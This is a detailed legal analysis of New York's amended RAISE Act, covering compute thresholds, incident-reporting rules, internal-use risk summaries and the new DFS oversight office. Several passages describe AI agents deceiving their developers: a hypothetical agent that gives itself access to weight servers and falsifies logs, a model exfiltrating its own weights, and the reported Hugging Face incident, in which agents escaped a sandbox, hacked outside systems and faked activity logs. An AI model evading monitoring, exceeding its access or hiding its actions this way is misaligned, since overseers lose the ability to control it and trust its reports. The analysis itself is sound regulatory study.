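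The company will probably publish one framework for both states, since maintaining two would invite questions about why they differ. California could then enforce each specific promise the company adds for New York, because its Attorney General can also seek penalties from a large developer that violates its own framework.

### Models trained with fewer than 10^26 operations

All of these duties depend on the definition of a frontier model, and many of the most capable models may fall outside it. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic co-founder and chief science officer Jared Kaplan disclosed in December 2026 that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that had advanced the frontier, had used fewer than 10^26 operations. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a LessWrong post, quotes Kaplan as adding that "in many cases they used considerably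 less".

Anthropic would remain a large frontier developer as long as it had trained at least one model above the threshold. It would still have to register, pay its share of costs and maintain a framework for its frontier models. But for a Claude model below the threshold:

- Anthropic would not owe a transparency report on release.
- Its framework would not have to cover the model.
- Its internal-use summaries could leave the model out.
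- It would not have to report an incident, even if the model escaped its control and people died.
- The ban on false statements about catastrophic risk would not apply to claims about the model.

The last two follow from the definitions, since a critical safety incident and a catastrophic risk must both involve a frontier model. A company that had trained only smaller models, and had not begun a training run meant to exceed 10^26 operations, would have no duties under the Act, whatever its revenue.

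#### How the Act counts computation

The Act counts computation used in later training as well as in the original run. If a developer used 7 × 10^25 operations to train a model and another 4 × 10^25 on reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trial and error, the total would be 1.1 × 10^26, making it a frontier model. This does not by itself bring the smaller Claude models under the Act because, according to backslashN, Anthropic clarified that its figure already includes reinforcement learning and other later training.

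Successive versions are harder to classify. Suppose a company trains version 1 with 6 × 10^25 operations, continues training it with 3 × 10^25 to make version 2, and adds another 3 × 10^25 for version 3. Each stage is below the threshold, but together they bring version 3 to 1.2 × 10^26. Vladimir Nesov, who commented on backslashN's post, thinks Anthropic and OpenAI probably do continue training existing models this way. If Anthropic's figures count only the new computation in each version, some Claude models that appear to be below the threshold could be above it.

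The method can also favor the developer. In distillation, a company trains a smaller model on the output of a larger one, and the smaller model can acquire much of the larger one's ability at a fraction of the cost. The June 2025 bill covered a model distilled from a frontier model if the computing for it cost more than $5 million, but the amended Act has no such provision. A new model that learns from a larger model's answers is not obviously a modification of the larger model, so the larger model's computation probably does not count. Nesov guesses that Anthropic may have made its 2026 model Claude Opus 4.8 partly by distillation. If so, the June 2025 bill might have covered a model that the amended Act does not.

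Outsiders can't easily check how much computation a company used to train a model, and section 1421 does not require the company to publish it. Nesov previously estimated that Anthropic used about 3 × 10^26 operations to train its Opus 4 models, but now thinks that several of them used fewer than 10^26. A regulator that relied on public estimates could make the same mistake.

#### Keeping the threshold current

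Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.14* requires California's Department of Technology to recommend by 1 January 2027, and every year after that, whether to update the law's definitions so that they still cover models and developers at the frontier. The California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* lists what the department has to consider, including whether a company can know before training that the law will apply to it and whether outsiders can verify the answer. Companies plan their large training runs, so they can usually tell in advance whether they will cross a computation threshold, but this is hard for outsiders to verify.

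These are only recommendations. An earlier version of SB 53 would have let California's Attorney General change by regulation which developers the bill covered, but lawmakers removed that power, according to the California State Assembly committee's analysis. Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* favors a limited law but argues that SB 53's value depends partly on whether the state keeps its definition of "frontier" up to date.

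New York has no comparable yearly review of its definitions. The DFS office can recommend changes to the Act in its annual report, but the first report is not due until January 2028. The office can make rules on implementation and additional reporting, but it probably cannot use them to change a number that the Legislature wrote into the statute. If California lowers its threshold in 2027, a model could be subject to SB 53 but exempt from the RAISE Act until New York's lawmakers amend the definition.

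## Reporting safety incidents and internal risk assessments

The framework and the transparency report are public. Section 1422 of the amended Act adds two kinds of report that go only to the state. Every frontier developer must report safety incidents, and large frontier developers must also submit summaries of their assessments of the risks from using their models internally.

### What counts as a critical safety incident

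Section 1420, in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, defines a critical safety incident as any of four events:

1. someone gains access to, alters or copies out a frontier model's weights without authorization, and death or bodily injury results;
2. a catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm;
3. a loss of control of a frontier model causes death or bodily injury;
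4. a frontier model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, outside an evaluation designed to elicit that behavior, and in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

The first three categories require actual harm, but very different amounts of it. A single minor injury is enough for the theft of weights or a loss of control to qualify. The second category probably requires far more. A catastrophic risk is defined as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or more than $1 billion in property damage, so it has arguably not materialized until harm on that scale occurs.

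Property damage therefore counts only above $1 billion. If a model escaped its developer's control and destroyed $900 million worth of data without hurting anyone, none of the first three categories would apply. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* describes a loss of control as reportable if it results in "major property damage", but the third category mentions only death and bodily injury.

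Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, report that California and Illinois use the same four categories. They object that if a law covers only deaths and massive damage, officials will learn little from the reports that they would not learn anyway. This is convincing for the second category, since a disaster on that scale would be in the news within hours, but less so for the first and third. If a model injures one worker in a laboratory, the public may never hear of it, or may hear of an accident without learning that a model caused it.

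The June 2025 bill covered more kinds of event, which it called "safety incidents", but only large developers had to report them. S6953-A, the version before the one that passed, appears on the New York State Senate's website and lists four kinds:

- a frontier model acting on its own, other than at a user's request;
- theft, escape, accidental release or malicious use of a model's weights, or unauthorized access to them;
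- a critical failure of technical or administrative controls;
- unauthorized use of a frontier model.

Any of these was reportable if it gave "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm". The bill that passed also counted any known case of critical harm, according to the law firm Willkie (2025). Some descriptions of the current law still use the old list. For example, the law firm Jones Walker gives it just before describing the DFS office, which the June 2025 bill did not create.

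Under the June 2025 bill, a theft or a failed safeguard was reportable if there was evidence that it had increased danger. The amended Act makes such evidence sufficient only when the model has also deceived its developer. Any other incident is reportable only if someone is hurt or property damage exceeds $1 billion. The amendments extended the reporting duty to smaller frontier developers but narrowed the range of events that any developer has to report.

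### When a report is due

A frontier developer must report a critical safety incident to the DFS office within 72 hours of either determining that one has occurred or learning facts sufficient to establish a reasonable belief that one has. The second condition can be met even if no one at the company has concluded that an incident occurred.

Suppose a company learns at 9 a.m. on Monday that one of its models, while operating laboratory equipment, ignored repeated commands to stop and burned a technician. At noon on Thursday, its investigators conclude that this was a loss of control. Monday's facts were probably enough for a reasonable belief, so the report is due at 9 a.m. on Thursday, three hours before the investigators finish. If the deadline ran from their conclusion, the report would be due at noon on Sunday.

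The sensible reading is that the earlier of the two triggers controls. Because the Act joins them with "or", a company might argue that it can choose the later one. That would make the second trigger almost useless, since a company rarely determines that an incident has happened before it has facts to support a reasonable belief.

California allows 15 days from discovery, five times as long as New York. The law firm Davis Polk lists this among the most notable differences between the two laws. The company in the example would have until at least the Tuesday of the third week to report to California.

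| | June 2025 bill | SB 53 | Amended Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must report | Large developers | All frontier developers | All frontier developers |
| Ordinary deadline | 72 hours | 15 days | 72 hours |
| What starts the clock | Learning of the incident, or of facts supporting a reasonable belief | Discovering the incident | Determining that an incident occurred, or learning facts supporting a reasonable belief |
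| Imminent risk to life | No separate deadline | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Who receives the ordinary report | Attorney General and the state's homeland security division | Office of Emergency Services | DFS office |

The entry for recipients under the June 2025 bill is based on Hunton's summary. Under the amended Act, the Attorney General receives a report only if the DFS office forwards it. The office may also designate an equivalent federal reporting system that developers can use to meet the 72-hour rule.

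If a developer finds that a critical safety incident puts anyone in immediate danger of death or serious physical harm, it has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police or a public safety agency. These agencies can respond to an emergency, which a financial regulator usually can't. Section 1422 makes the 72-hour rule "subject to" the 24-hour rule, so a company might argue that once it has warned the police, it doesn't have to report to the DFS office. But the two rules have different purposes and recipients, and a careful company would comply with both.

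A company that learns more after its first report may file an amended one, but it does not have to. The state could be left with only what the company wrote on the third day, when it may not have known the cause or the full extent of the harm. The DFS office could fix this, because section 1429 lets it consider requiring further information after an incident.

Arnold and Llerena doubt that every incident needs a fast report, and for many they would allow more time so that staff can deal with the problem first. Where a quick report would interfere with that work, they suggest a simple notice at once and a thorough report later. New York's 72-hour report is short enough to serve as the simple notice, but nothing yet requires a thorough report afterward.

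### What a report contains and who can file one

The DFS office has to set up a way of reporting that covers four things:

- the date of the incident;
- the reasons it qualifies as a critical safety incident;
- a short and plain statement describing it;
- whether it was associated with the developer's internal use of a frontier model.

The first three come from the June 2025 bill. The fourth lets the office separate incidents inside AI companies from incidents among their customers.

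A company could complete such a report in half a page. It would not have to explain how it found the problem, how long the problem had gone unnoticed, whether there had been earlier signs, whether the harm was continuing or what it had done in response. Arnold and Llerena list similar questions about the Hugging Face incident and argue that officials need rulemaking and investigative powers to get answers. The DFS office has rulemaking power and can use it to add to the required contents.

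Members of the public can report incidents through the same mechanism. The DFS office must review the reports that developers submit, but it may choose whether to review those from the public. The office therefore doesn't have to study every complaint about a chatbot, but it could also fail to read a well-founded warning from an outside researcher, or from an employee who thinks the company should have reported something and hasn't.

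California already runs a similar system. In *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*, the state's emergency services office (Cal OES) links to a portal where developers and the public can confidentially report critical safety incidents. Developers can also use the portal to submit summaries of risk from internal use.

### Summaries of risk from internal use

AI companies often use their most capable models themselves before anyone else can, sometimes with fewer safeguards. Transparency reports don't cover models that a company never releases, so under the Act the state learns about those models mainly from internal-use summaries.

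A large frontier developer must send the DFS office a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of its frontier models, normally every three months. The developer can ask in writing for another reasonable schedule, but the office has to agree. In California, the developer sets the schedule and only has to notify the state. New York's office can therefore refuse to let a developer report once a year, while California apparently can do so only if that schedule is unreasonable.

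The value of the summaries depends on the assessments behind them, and the Act sets no minimum standard for those assessments. A company's framework has to cover them, but the company writes the framework and could commit itself to one brief assessment a year. Three of its four quarterly summaries might then have nothing to summarize. Arnold and Llerena warn that this kind of duty rewards companies for assessing their models less often or less rigorously. The DFS office could reduce that incentive by specifying in its rules what a summary must cover.

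The office must provide a confidential way to submit the summaries. It must also take all reasonable precautions to limit access to authorized staff and protect the summaries from anyone else. A summary might reveal what an unreleased model can do and where a company's controls are weak, which would interest competitors and hackers. The office may still share summaries with other government bodies, including the Attorney General.

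Incident reports and internal-use summaries are both exempt from New York's Freedom of Information Law, which gives the public access to government records. For the summaries, section 1422(6) cites section 1421, although the duty to send them is in section 1422. This is probably because the drafters adapted California's SB 53, whose exemption, as CounselStack reproduces it, cites the section containing California's duty.

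### Stolen weights without an injury

Suppose a hacker breaks into a company's servers and copies the weights of its best frontier model. The company finds out the next day, and nobody has been hurt.

The company does not have to report the theft under the amended Act. The first category covers stolen weights only if death or bodily injury results. The other categories do not apply because there has been no catastrophe and no injury from a loss of control, and the model has not deceived anyone. The company would not have to report the theft even if the thief worked for a hostile government or posted the weights online.

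The 24-hour rule applies only to something that is already a critical safety incident. The Act would therefore not require a warning even if the company learned that the thief was about to use the model in an attack, which could put lives in imminent danger. The company would still have strong reasons to call the police, and other laws might require it to do so. Section 1424 leaves those duties in place.

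If someone used the stolen model six months later and injured one person, the theft would become a critical safety incident. The company would have 72 hours to report it, starting when it learned enough to connect the injury to the theft. That connection could be hard to make because the company would not control the stolen copy or see how people were using it.

The result would also be different if the model had copied out its own weights and hidden this from its developer, which could fall under the fourth category even if no one was injured. The June 2025 bill listed theft of weights as a safety incident, and the loss of a highly capable model would probably have been demonstrable evidence of increased risk. Arnold and Llerena recommend that laws make model theft reportable even if it has caused no harm. This would be the easiest improvement, because a company can confirm a theft without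 first deciding what the model intended or how dangerous it is.

### Deception outside a test

In a second hypothetical case, a company uses one of its frontier models to maintain its software. The model works as an agent, meaning that it carries out long tasks with little supervision. An engineer discovers that the agent gave itself access to the servers that store unreleased weights and altered the activity logs to hide this. Nobody has been hurt, and the weights are still on the servers.

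Only the fourth category could apply, and the company has to check each part of it. Altering the logs is a deceptive technique, and the agent used it against the developer to get around the developer's monitoring. The agent was doing ordinary work at the time, not undergoing an evaluation. The company still has to decide whether the agent's conduct demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

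The Act does not define "materially increased" or specify a baseline. The natural baseline is the risk the company previously believed the model posed. Measured against that, the company probably has to report, because an agent that can secretly reach its own weights is much closer to evading its developer's control, one of the three routes to catastrophe in the Act's definition. The company could argue that reaching a server is still far from killing more than 50 people. A similar argument would probably succeed if the agent had only faked the result of a minor software check to finish a task sooner.

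The company would have no duty to report if the agent had tampered with its logs during a test designed to find out whether it would. Companies need to be able to run such tests freely, and they might run fewer if they had to report each successful one to the state. The duty would also not apply if the agent had deceived a customer but done nothing to subvert its developer's controls or monitoring, because the fourth category does not cover such conduct, however dangerous.

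The 72 hours also don't start until the company has facts that support a reasonable belief in every part of the definition, including the increased risk. Arnold and Llerena consider this a basic flaw, since officials want incident reports partly to find out whether a model was deceptive and how dangerous it is. A company reporting under this category must also state in writing that its own model has demonstrated an increased risk of catastrophe, which few companies will want to do in a doubtful case, even confidentially.

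### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI agents being evaluated for hacking ability reached Hugging Face's systems without permission. The amended Act was not yet in force. If it had been, two conditions would have applied before the definition of a critical safety incident.

First, the models had to be frontier models. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes most of the activity to an internal research model "comparable in scale to GPT‑5.6 Sol", but doesn't give the amount of computation used to train it. Second, the models needed a link to New York. An internal model might not have one unless staff or computers in the state were involved in building or running it. Agents based on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had already released, also took part, so the company could not have relied only on the argument that an internal model had no link to New York.

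The first three categories would not have applied, so the answer depends on the fourth. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) reported that the agents had escaped OpenAI's control, but the incident caused no known death or injury and nothing close to $1 billion in damage.

#### Whether the fourth category applied

In July, Arnold and Llerena wrote that it was "far from clear" that the incident met every part of the test. They could not tell whether the agents had tried to hide their actions or had simply used every available means to complete their task. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, later reported that the nonprofit evaluator METR had found that the agents faked parts of their own activity logs, which largely settles the question of concealment.

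Arnold and Llerena are right that SB 53's exception for evaluations arguably did not apply to the incident. The exception covers only an evaluation designed to elicit "this behavior", meaning deception that subverts the developer's controls or monitoring, and OpenAI was testing whether its models could hack. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reads the exception too broadly when it states that SB 53 expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running.

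They considered increased catastrophic risk the hardest part to satisfy, because the incident caused limited financial loss and nothing close to mass injury or destruction. But the fourth category concerns what an incident demonstrates about future risk, and a harmless incident can demonstrate a lot. The agents evaded their developer's control and carried out a cyberattack that no human had directed, and the definition of catastrophic risk includes both kinds of conduct. OpenAI later called the incident a "warning shot" and wrote that the capabilities of current models "present the possibility of loss-of-control incidents". After publishing that, a company would have difficulty arguing that the incident had demonstrated no material increase in risk.

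California officials reached the opposite conclusion under the same definition. At a legislative hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services testified that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report. His view deserves weight because his office administers SB 53, but he testified 16 days before OpenAI and METR published their findings. A spokesperson for the office later told Mission Local that SB 53 was not intended to make every cybersecurity incident at an AI company reportable. That is true of the law in general, but it doesn't address the evidence of deception. The DFS office does not have to follow California's interpretation.

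If the two preliminary conditions were met, a report would probably have been due, given the evidence published in August. In July, OpenAI could have argued in good faith that no report was due.

#### When the report would have been due

It is also unclear when a report would have been due, if one was required. A security alert led OpenAI to investigate on 19 July, and the company connected its agents to the Hugging Face breach the next day. If those facts supported a reasonable belief that a safety incident had occurred, the 72 hours would have ended on 22 or 23 July. Under California's rule, a report on an incident discovered on 20 July would have been due by 4 August. OpenAI publicly disclosed its involvement on 21 July, and a spokesperson told Bloomberg that the company had communicated with law enforcement and other authorities, according to KQED. Neither the disclosure nor those communications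 would have counted as a report to the DFS office.

The clock could also have started earlier or later. An internal OpenAI team had noticed early signs in late May, before the breach, but the leaders who dealt with a related security problem in early July did not understand the significance of those signs. The Act does not specify whose knowledge counts as the company's. If OpenAI discovered the faked logs only during its later investigation, it could argue that it had no reasonable belief in deception until then.

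Under the June 2025 bill, officials would not have needed to resolve the argument about deception, because the agents had acted without a user's request and technical controls had failed. OpenAI would still have had to decide whether the incident was demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm.

Even if the law had clearly required a report, New York would have learned much less from it than OpenAI eventually told the public. The report would have needed to include only the date, the reasons, a short description and the fact that the company was using the models internally. OpenAI's public disclosures were voluntary, however, and the company controlled their scope. METR and Redwood Research investigated jointly but could examine only the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July, and they agreed not to assess how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, according to Mission Local.

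## The oversight office in the Department of Financial Services

Incident reports and internal-use summaries go to an office within DFS that reports to the Superintendent of Financial Services and implements the Act. The amended Act creates this office in a single definition, in section 1420. It doesn't set the office's size or budget, and it doesn't require anyone there to know about AI. The office's name, DIGIT, doesn't come from the Act.

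### Reviewing reports and informing the Legislature

The Act sets no deadline for the office's review of a developer's incident report and does not specify what should follow. If a developer reported that its model had hidden activity from the developer's monitoring, the office could ask the developer about it, pass the report to another agency or do nothing more, but it could not order the developer to take the model offline.

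Section 1422 lets the office decide which reports to share with other government bodies, based on factors such as the incident's severity and any continuing risk. The office must consider sending reports to the Attorney General but does not have to send them. Fingerlakes1.com's *New York plans November registration push for large AI developers* (2026) notes that nothing in the governor's announcement makes a report from the public proof of a violation or the start of an enforcement action.

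From 1 January 2028, the office must also produce a yearly report. It has to include:

- anonymized and aggregated information about the incidents the office has reviewed since the last report;
- anything else the office considers relevant to the safety of frontier models;
- recommended changes to the Act, if any;
- other developments relevant to the Act's purposes.

S8828 requires the office to send this report only to the governor, the leaders of both parties in each house, and the senior members of two technology committees. Fingerlakes1.com describes the report as public, but the bill does not require the office to publish it. The office is free to do so, and the Act's exemptions from the Freedom of Information Law do not cover the report.

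Anonymity will be difficult because there are so few frontier developers. If the office reviewed only one incident in 2027, readers might be able to guess the company from almost any detail. The office could leave the details out, but then lawmakers would learn little more than that an incident had happened, and they might learn that a year late.

### The disclosure statement

The office gets its basic information about large frontier developers from the disclosure statement. Section 1428, which appears on its own in the New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026), requires each statement to give:

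- the company's identity and every name under which it does business;
- the address of its main place of business and of each office in New York State;
- its significant owners, and for a private company its recent former owners;
- the names and details of a first, second and third contact person.

The first contact is responsible for receiving questions from the office and other government bodies. The Act does not expressly require that person, or anyone else at the company, to answer them.

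Nothing on this list concerns the company's models. But the statement must also contain any other information the office requires, so the office could ask each company which models it has trained with more than 10^26 operations. This would be one of the most useful additions, because outsiders can't reliably estimate which models exceed that threshold.

A company must renew its statement every two years, or earlier if someone else acquires ownership of the frontier model or the information in the statement changes materially. For example, a company that files on 15 December 2026 would normally renew by 15 December 2028, but if it moved its headquarters in March 2027, it would probably have to renew then. The Act gives no grace period after a change. Since a company needs a current statement to operate, a careful company would file the new version on the day the change took effect.

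Some companies could also be unprepared for the first deadline. The revenue test uses the preceding calendar year, so a frontier developer that first passed $500 million in 2026 becomes a large frontier developer on 1 January 2027. It must have a statement on file that day, even though it may not have finished calculating its 2026 revenue.

Smaller frontier developers do not file statements, but they still have to report critical safety incidents. The office has no register of these developers and may not know a company exists until the company reports an incident.

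#### The public list

The office must publish a list of the large frontier developers that have filed, but the list cannot include the contact details. The Legislature would not have needed to exclude those details if it had wanted the list to contain only company names, so the office can probably publish owners and addresses too, although the Act doesn't clearly require it to.

Journalists and competitors will be able to see which AI companies are missing from the list, but the list will not show why. A well-known company might be breaking the law, or it might be exempt, for example because it has trained only models below the computing threshold.

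### Private and public owners

The ownership requirements are stricter for private companies. A private company must name everyone who holds 5% or more of it, and everyone who held that much at any time in the previous five years. A publicly traded company must name only those who hold 50% or more when it registers, and does not have to list former owners.

The Associated Press reported that Anthropic went public on 19 November 2026, nine days after New York opened registration. If Anthropic had filed during those nine days, it would have had to name every investor with at least 5%. Amazon and Google had each invested billions of dollars in the company while it was private, and either would have been listed if its stake reached 5%. If Anthropic filed after going public, it had to name only an owner with at least 50%, so its list may well be empty.

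If Anthropic had filed early, the longer list of investors would soon have been out of date. Going public brought in new shareholders and reduced the percentages held by the old ones, which was probably a material change. Anthropic would then have had to renew its statement under the rule for public companies, and the new statement could have left out every investor named in the first.

Federal securities rules offer a reasonable explanation for part of the gap. They already require investors with more than 5% of a listed company's voting shares to disclose their holdings publicly, so the office can look them up. The rules do not give the office New York's five-year list of former owners, and they may not cover a large stake without voting rights.

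The 50% rule is more useful for a laboratory inside a listed group. Google DeepMind, for example, would have to name its parent, Alphabet. This tells the office which group controls the laboratory, although Alphabet's ownership is already public knowledge.

### How far registration resembles a license

Section 1428(1) bars a large frontier developer from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in New York unless it has a current statement on file and has paid its share of costs. The ban includes development, so it applies while a company is training a model in the state, even months before any release.

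This requirement resembles a license in that a company must meet it before operating, must pay and renew, and can be fined for operating without having met it. The actual licenses DFS issues work differently. To get a BitLicense, which New York requires for many cryptocurrency businesses, a company applies to DFS, and the department investigates its finances, its experience and the character of the people who run it. DFS can refuse the application, and it can later suspend or revoke the license.

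The AI office has none of these powers under the Act. It can require a statement to be complete and true, but it cannot reject a company because its safety framework is poor or its latest model is dangerous. A company that files the correct information and pays has met the condition. Section 1428 is therefore a registration requirement, although its wording resembles that of a licensing law.

The office could make registration burdensome by asking for too much information, but it would still have no standard for rejecting a company. Section 1428 also doesn't let it order an unregistered company to stop training or withdraw a model, and the office can itself impose only a monetary penalty for a breach of the ban. Customers might mistake a company's presence on the state's list for approval of its safety practices, so the office should print a warning on the list.

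### Fee assessments

Large frontier developers pay for the office. DFS must divide the operating expenses of administering the Act among them "in pro rata shares". These expenses include indirect costs, which presumably cover part of the department's rent and computer systems. Smaller frontier developers pay nothing, although the office must also review their incident reports.

The Act does not specify what the shares should be proportional to, and the choice could greatly change a company's bill. For example, if administering the law cost $10 million a year and five large developers had combined revenue of $200 billion, an equal split would charge each developer $2 million. A split by revenue would charge a developer with $1 billion in revenue $50,000. DFS could also use the number of frontier models or the amount of computation, which correspond more closely to the office's work but are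 harder to verify.

Hochul's announcement on 21 September did not include the amounts companies would owe, according to Fingerlakes1.com. The Act sets no fixed maximum, but it limits the total to the cost of administering the Act, so DFS cannot use the charge to raise money for other purposes. The office can still hire more people, including the expensive technical staff it needs, without paying their salaries from the general state budget.

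The ban in section 1428(1) also covers companies that have not paid "the required share". The sensible reading is that no share is required until DFS has calculated it and asked for it. Otherwise every large developer could be breaking the law on 1 January because DFS had not yet billed it.

### The penalty of $1,000 a day

The office can penalize a company for operating without a current statement, giving false information in a statement, or failing to pay an assessment on time. It must first give the company notice and hold a hearing. The penalty for a missing statement or uncorrected false information is $1,000 a day.

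A large developer that should have a statement on file on 1 January 2027 but files it on 11 April, 100 days late, would face a penalty of $100,000, at $1,000 a day. A company with $500 million in annual revenue, the smallest that the requirement could apply to, takes in that much in less than two hours. It would have to stay unregistered for 1,000 days, nearly three years, before the daily penalties reached $1 million.

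The office can also levy "an amount equal to the assessments owed". This could mean the unpaid fees themselves or a penalty of the same size on top of them. If the company in the example owed $2 million and had paid none of it, the total would be $2.1 million on the first reading and $4.1 million on the second. The first reading fits the wording better because the section lets the office levy "civil penalties, fees, and costs", and the unpaid assessments are the obvious fees.

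On that reading, a company that registers but pays late risks very little. The daily penalty does not apply to late payment, and the Act does not provide for interest, so the company would owe only the original amount and possibly the costs of the hearing.

Only the Attorney General can seek penalties of $1 million, and only in court. The headline of Chip Dispatch's report on the portal mentions fines of that size alongside registration, which could mislead readers about the office's powers. Chip Dispatch also reported that a state spokesperson declined to give specifics about what New York would do to companies that failed to register.

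The weak penalty may not matter much for the best-known companies. They would have trouble explaining to customers and investors why they were missing from a public list, and registering costs them little. The penalty matters more for a company that wants to hide its owners or disputes whether the Act covers it, since that company might rather pay $365,000 a year than register.

### What the office can change by rule

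Section 1429 lets the office adopt rules to implement the Act "as needed". If the office decides that more information would help safety and transparency, it may also consider additional reporting or publication requirements. The section's examples include providing information after a critical safety incident and sending safety frameworks to the office.

The better reading of "consider" is that the office can adopt such requirements under its general rulemaking power. A company might argue that the office may only think about them, but that would make the provision pointless, because an agency doesn't need a law to do that.

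The office could issue rules to fill gaps in what incident reports and internal-use summaries must contain. It could also require companies to disclose how much computation they used to train each model. Finally, it could explain terms that the Act leaves open, such as what "in detail" requires of a framework.

The most valuable rule might be one that requires companies to send the office their unredacted frameworks. Section 1421 allows companies to redact documents when they publish them, and sending a document to the office is not publication. The office would need to protect the full versions. The Act's own exemptions from the Freedom of Information Law do not cover frameworks, so the office would have to rely on general exemptions such as the one for trade secrets.

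The office probably can't change the Act's definitions, including the computation and revenue thresholds. Section 1429 also doesn't give it a basis for banning unsafe releases, raising the penalties or extending registration to smaller developers.

Model theft is a harder case. The office could not redefine "critical safety incident" to include stolen model weights when nobody has been hurt. But it might create a separate duty to report thefts, because section 1429 allows additional reporting requirements and its examples are not exhaustive. A company would reply that the Legislature removed the June 2025 bill's coverage of theft and that an agency can't restore it.

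New York courts take that kind of argument seriously. In *Boreali v. Axelrod* (1987), the state's highest court struck down restrictions on indoor smoking because a health council had used a broad grant of power to make policy choices that belonged to the Legislature. The AI office would have a better case than the health council did, since section 1429 specifically mentions new reporting requirements. Asking lawmakers to amend the definition would still be safer.

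The same limit applies to an idea Hochul raised in September. She said the state could look into safeguards such as an AI "kill switch", Spangler reported. Under section 1429, the office could probably make companies report whether they can shut a model down quickly. New York would probably need a new law to make them build that ability.

### Examination and subpoena powers

DFS examiners can inspect a bank's records to check whether its reports are accurate. It is unclear whether the department can do anything similar at an AI company. The amended Act gives the office no express power to inspect premises, examine records or demand testimony. The Act is part of the General Business Law and does not refer to the Financial Services Law, which created DFS and contains many of the superintendent's general powers.

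DFS could argue that those powers come with the office, because it is part of the department and answers to the superintendent. Lawmakers who give an existing agency a new task usually expect it to use the powers it already has. An office that could never check a company's statements would also have trouble implementing the law.

The companies can reasonably answer that the Legislature wrote the Financial Services Law for banking, insurance and other financial products, and that training a language model is none of these. Section 1429 also mentions the transmission of frameworks as something the office may consider requiring, a mention that would hardly have been needed if DFS could already demand any document it wanted.

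The companies' argument seems stronger for routine, bank-style examinations. It is less clear whether it holds for a subpoena in a particular investigation, and a court may have to decide that when a company first refuses one. The office has clearer authority in a hearing about registration or unpaid fees, because New York's State Administrative Procedure Act generally lets the officer presiding over an agency hearing subpoena witnesses and documents. Those subpoenas would help the office establish who owns a company, but not whether the company followed its safety framework.

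In September, the department's acting superintendent, Kaitlin Asrow, said the office was building a process to examine companies' safety frameworks and emerging risks, according to Fingerlakes1.com. The office can read published frameworks, compare them and ask questions without any special power. To get unpublished information, it may need the companies' cooperation or a new rule.

### Setting up the office in 2026

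On 21 September 2026, a little over three months before the RAISE Act was due to take effect, Hochul named Marc Gilman deputy director for its implementation. He was the office's first full-time employee. Gilman is a technology lawyer who had been general counsel and vice president of compliance at Theta Lake, an AI security company in California, and had taught at Fordham University's law school.

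DFS staff with experience in technology and cybersecurity were already working on the law when he started, and Fingerlakes1.com reported that the department expected to make more full-time hires. A compliance lawyer is a sensible first choice for an office that must begin by designing forms, collecting fees and writing rules, but he will need colleagues who can judge whether a company's test for dangerous biological knowledge is sound.

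The office opened its registration portal on 10 November, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). This gave companies just over seven weeks to register before the 1 January 2027 deadline. Hochul had said in September that her administration was considering further AI safety measures, but did not announce a specific rule or bill.

#### The research center at Binghamton

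New York hopes to get some of the missing technical expertise from universities. On the day the portal opened, Hochul launched the New York Center for AI Responsibility and Research (NYCAIRR) at Binghamton University, part of the State University of New York (SUNY). Chip Dispatch reported that the center will evaluate advanced AI systems independently and work with the DFS office to review companies' safety frameworks.

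Slashdot's *New York Launches Nation's First State AI Testing Program* (2026), quoting Politico, reports that the program is funded by a $30 million gift from Tom Secunda, a co-founder of Bloomberg, and $25 million from SUNY and the state. Jeannette Wing of Columbia University and Greg Morrisett of Cornell Tech will lead the work, and more than 80 researchers from across New York will contribute. Wing said researchers need new techniques to detect and prevent harm from swarms of AI agents acting on their own.

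These researchers could greatly improve the office's reviews, because a specialist can notice when a company has chosen a test its models will always pass, or when a safeguard has failed in published experiments. However, SUNY has described the center's purpose as foundational research into the safety, security and transparency of AI, which is different from routinely checking documents for a regulator. How well the arrangement works will depend on how much time busy academics give to it.

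The Act does not mention the center or give it any right to information. The center's researchers can read the public versions of frameworks and test publicly available models, but they need a company's permission to test an unreleased model. The Act provides for sharing confidential reports only with other "governmental entities". A center at a state university may qualify, but Columbia is private. The office could perhaps authorize individual researchers as its own advisers, with strict rules on secrecy and on their ties to AI companies.

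### A financial regulator for AI companies

DFS is a reasonable place for the office because it already does much of the same work in regulating banks and insurers, including registering companies, collecting assessments, protecting confidential filings and holding hearings. Its cybersecurity regulation also gives financial companies 72 hours to report certain incidents, the same deadline as in the amended Act.

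Loring (2026), in *New York's RAISE Act*, points to DFS's reputation for enforcing cybersecurity rules and contrasts the department with California's emergency services office. DFS is better suited to oversight before anything has gone wrong because, as a supervisor, it is used to reading regular filings from companies that appear healthy. An emergency agency is better prepared to respond once people are in danger, but under the RAISE Act's 24-hour rule the most urgent warnings go to police and public safety agencies anyway. Another practical advantage of choosing DFS is the financial platform Narayan proposes for exchanging safety reports between states.

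The main argument against DFS is that its experience is financial. An examiner who can spot a bank with too little capital has no particular ability to judge whether a model could help someone make a virus or is deceiving its developer. The state's homeland security division, which would have received incident reports under the June 2025 bill, at least deals with weapons and attacks.

The superintendent also oversees all of New York's banking and insurance industries, so a small AI office could struggle for attention, especially during a financial crisis. Because the governor appoints the superintendent, a governor who lost interest in AI safety could leave the office understaffed without changing the law. The fee assessments make it harder to blame understaffing on the budget, but they don't force DFS to hire anyone.

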